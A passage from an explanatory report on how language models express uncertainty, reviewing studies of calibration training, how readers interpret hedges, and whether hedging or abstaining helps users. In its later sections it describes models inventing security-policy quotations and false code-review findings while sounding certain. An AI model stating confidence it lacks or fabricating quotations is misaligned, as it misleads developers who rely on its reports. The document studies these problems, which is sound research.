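| No further training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Specialised prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
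| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Rewards without the second judgement | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Full method, as numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| Full method, as words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

These scores are averages over ten sets of questions, although the reward training used 2,000 questions from only one of them. Liu and colleagues revised the faithfulness measure to make it less sensitive to how a model's confidence is distributed, so the scores aren't comparable with those in FUT's own study. The second judgement mattered far more for Qwen than for Llama. FUT generalised less well here than in its developers' tests and lowered Qwen's accuracy by 17 points, though researchers with a competing method may not always get the best results from it.

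With the specialised prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.61 for faithfulness and was 69% accurate, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and was 78% accurate. Both were more accurate than the trained 8-billion-parameter models. Gemini is still the better choice for someone who needs right answers, but the small models' wording is a better guide to which of their answers to doubt.

### What readers take a hedge to mean

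Readers may misjudge how much doubt a hedge expresses, even when the hedge is faithful to the model's confidence. Terranova and colleagues compared internal, verbalised and perceived confidence, and found that speakers of different languages rated hedges differently. Italian and Hindi speakers assigned higher confidence to the most doubtful phrases, and Japanese speakers assigned lower confidence to the most certain ones. A model wrote the phrases separately in each language, so differences in wording may explain part of the gap, and each language had at most ten raters. Still, a fixed table of phrases based on English speakers probably won't suit speakers of every language.

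In the same study, token probabilities ranked first among confidence measures on multiple-choice questions. When the models had to write out their answers, both hedges and token probabilities were poorly calibrated, but hedges were slightly better, with an error of 0.49 compared with 0.54. The probability of a written sentence partly reflects how ordinary its phrasing is, which has little to do with whether it is true. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, so results may differ for the largest commercial models.

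### Whether people act on hedges

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley tested how hedges affect people's decisions. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which one player describes a piece and a model places it out of the player's sight. The model had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time. Each of 210 participants saw one version of the model's messages and decided whether to accept each move or step in.

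| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges where the model reported high uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message plus a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

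With the original messages, participants couldn't tell correct results from incorrect ones at all. A description helped because they could compare it with what they had asked for. But the researchers made sure that the description matched the piece placed, and participants couldn't use an invented detail to make that check.

Well-placed hedges cut acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 percentage points and of correct moves by only 5. But the researchers placed them using the right answers, which a real model doesn't have. When they used the model's own reported uncertainty instead, acceptance fell by 7 points for wrong moves and 19 for correct ones. On these moves, that uncertainty was no better than chance at separating right from wrong, so the hedges made people more cautious in general and did more harm than good.

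Showing uncertainty for individual claims may also change whether people check them. In Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 people answered hard medical questions with help from a model that was wrong half the time. A quarter saw no uncertainty information. The others saw uncertainty shown as one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each word.

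The single score had no clear effect on how often people agreed with the model. With scores for each step, people clicked a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. Shading on words raised agreement from 67% to 73%, with about the same increase when the model was wrong as when it was right. No version made people's answers significantly more accurate.

These scores came from an older model, GPT-4o mini, and the researchers deliberately didn't select questions on which its uncertainty was informative. Better scores might have helped more. The drop in checking is still a concern for security reports and quotations, because a reader who treats an unmarked claim as verified may not open the source. Villavicencio and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement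 of uncertainty did.

### The price of caution

A model can avoid misleading people by declining to answer, but current models seldom do. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found, as Mohamadi and colleagues had, that leading models almost never abstained even when the penalty for errors made frequent abstention the best strategy. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either. Newer models sometimes abstain, though the Artificial Analysis scores imply that GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each declined fewer than a tenth of the questions.

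Developers have a reason to limit abstention, because it also withholds correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, a realistic figure for factual questions. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers, so a user asking 100 questions would get about 36 correct answers instead of 75. At an AUROC of 0.85, near the top of what they found in the literature, it would still withhold about 28% of its correct answers. That share falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

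They argue that hedging avoids most of this loss, because the user still gets the uncertain answers, marked as such. This works well when answers are quick to check, but less well for a curl maintainer, who needs as long to investigate a report that a function "possibly" frees memory twice as a report that it does.

Hedges are also less useful when they are attached to sound claims. In the puzzle game, a rule that hedged whenever the model's uncertainty was above its median would have hedged 57% to 68% of wrong moves and 41% to 48% of correct ones. At rates in the middle of those ranges, a code review with 15 sound findings and 5 false ones would hedge about seven of the sound findings and three of the false ones. A developer who checked all ten would find that most were sound, and two false findings would remain among the ten without a hedge.

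After a few such reviews, the developer might reasonably stop reading the hedges. Poelitz and colleagues cite evidence that people's willingness to accept a model's answers depends more on the accuracy they observe than on the model's stated confidence. Their experiment and the medical one each took participants about 24 minutes, which is too short to show whether people learn to ignore warnings over weeks of use.

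### Errors that every sample repeats

FUT and the reward method both treat agreement between samples as confidence, so, like repeated code reviews, they miss errors that the model makes consistently. If a model gives the false SQL warning 95% of the time, FUT's table will label the warning "certain", and the training would then teach the model to sound surer of a false claim than before. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong.

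The agreement check can miss invented quotations for a different reason. It tests whether two answers contradict each other in meaning, not whether their wording matches. Ten reviews of a missing security policy might quote ten differently worded clauses that all require a new session identifier after login. None contradicts another, so the check could give every invented quotation high confidence. A test for identical wording would catch these quotations, but it would also lower the confidence given to faithful paraphrases.

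Long reports raise a similar problem. At least 98% of the answers in FUT's training data made only one claim, and two different answers to a question with one correct answer contradict each other. But a review that reports a flaw in the login function doesn't contradict one that reports a flaw in the logout function. An invented finding that appears in one sample out of ten could therefore count as fully consistent with the other nine. Counting only the samples that repeat a finding would fix this, but it would penalise true findings that the other reviews left out.

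The statement "I did not receive the policy" avoids these difficulties because it describes the model's input, so it stays true however consistently the model guesses the policy's contents. The application can supply the statement from its own record of the files. When the source is available, an agent can also use its doubt to decide when to look something up. Yona and colleagues consider this one of the main uses of such signals. A model that makes the same mistake every time shows no doubt that would trigger a search, so software would need to check details such as quotations and line numbers whether or not the model seems unsure.
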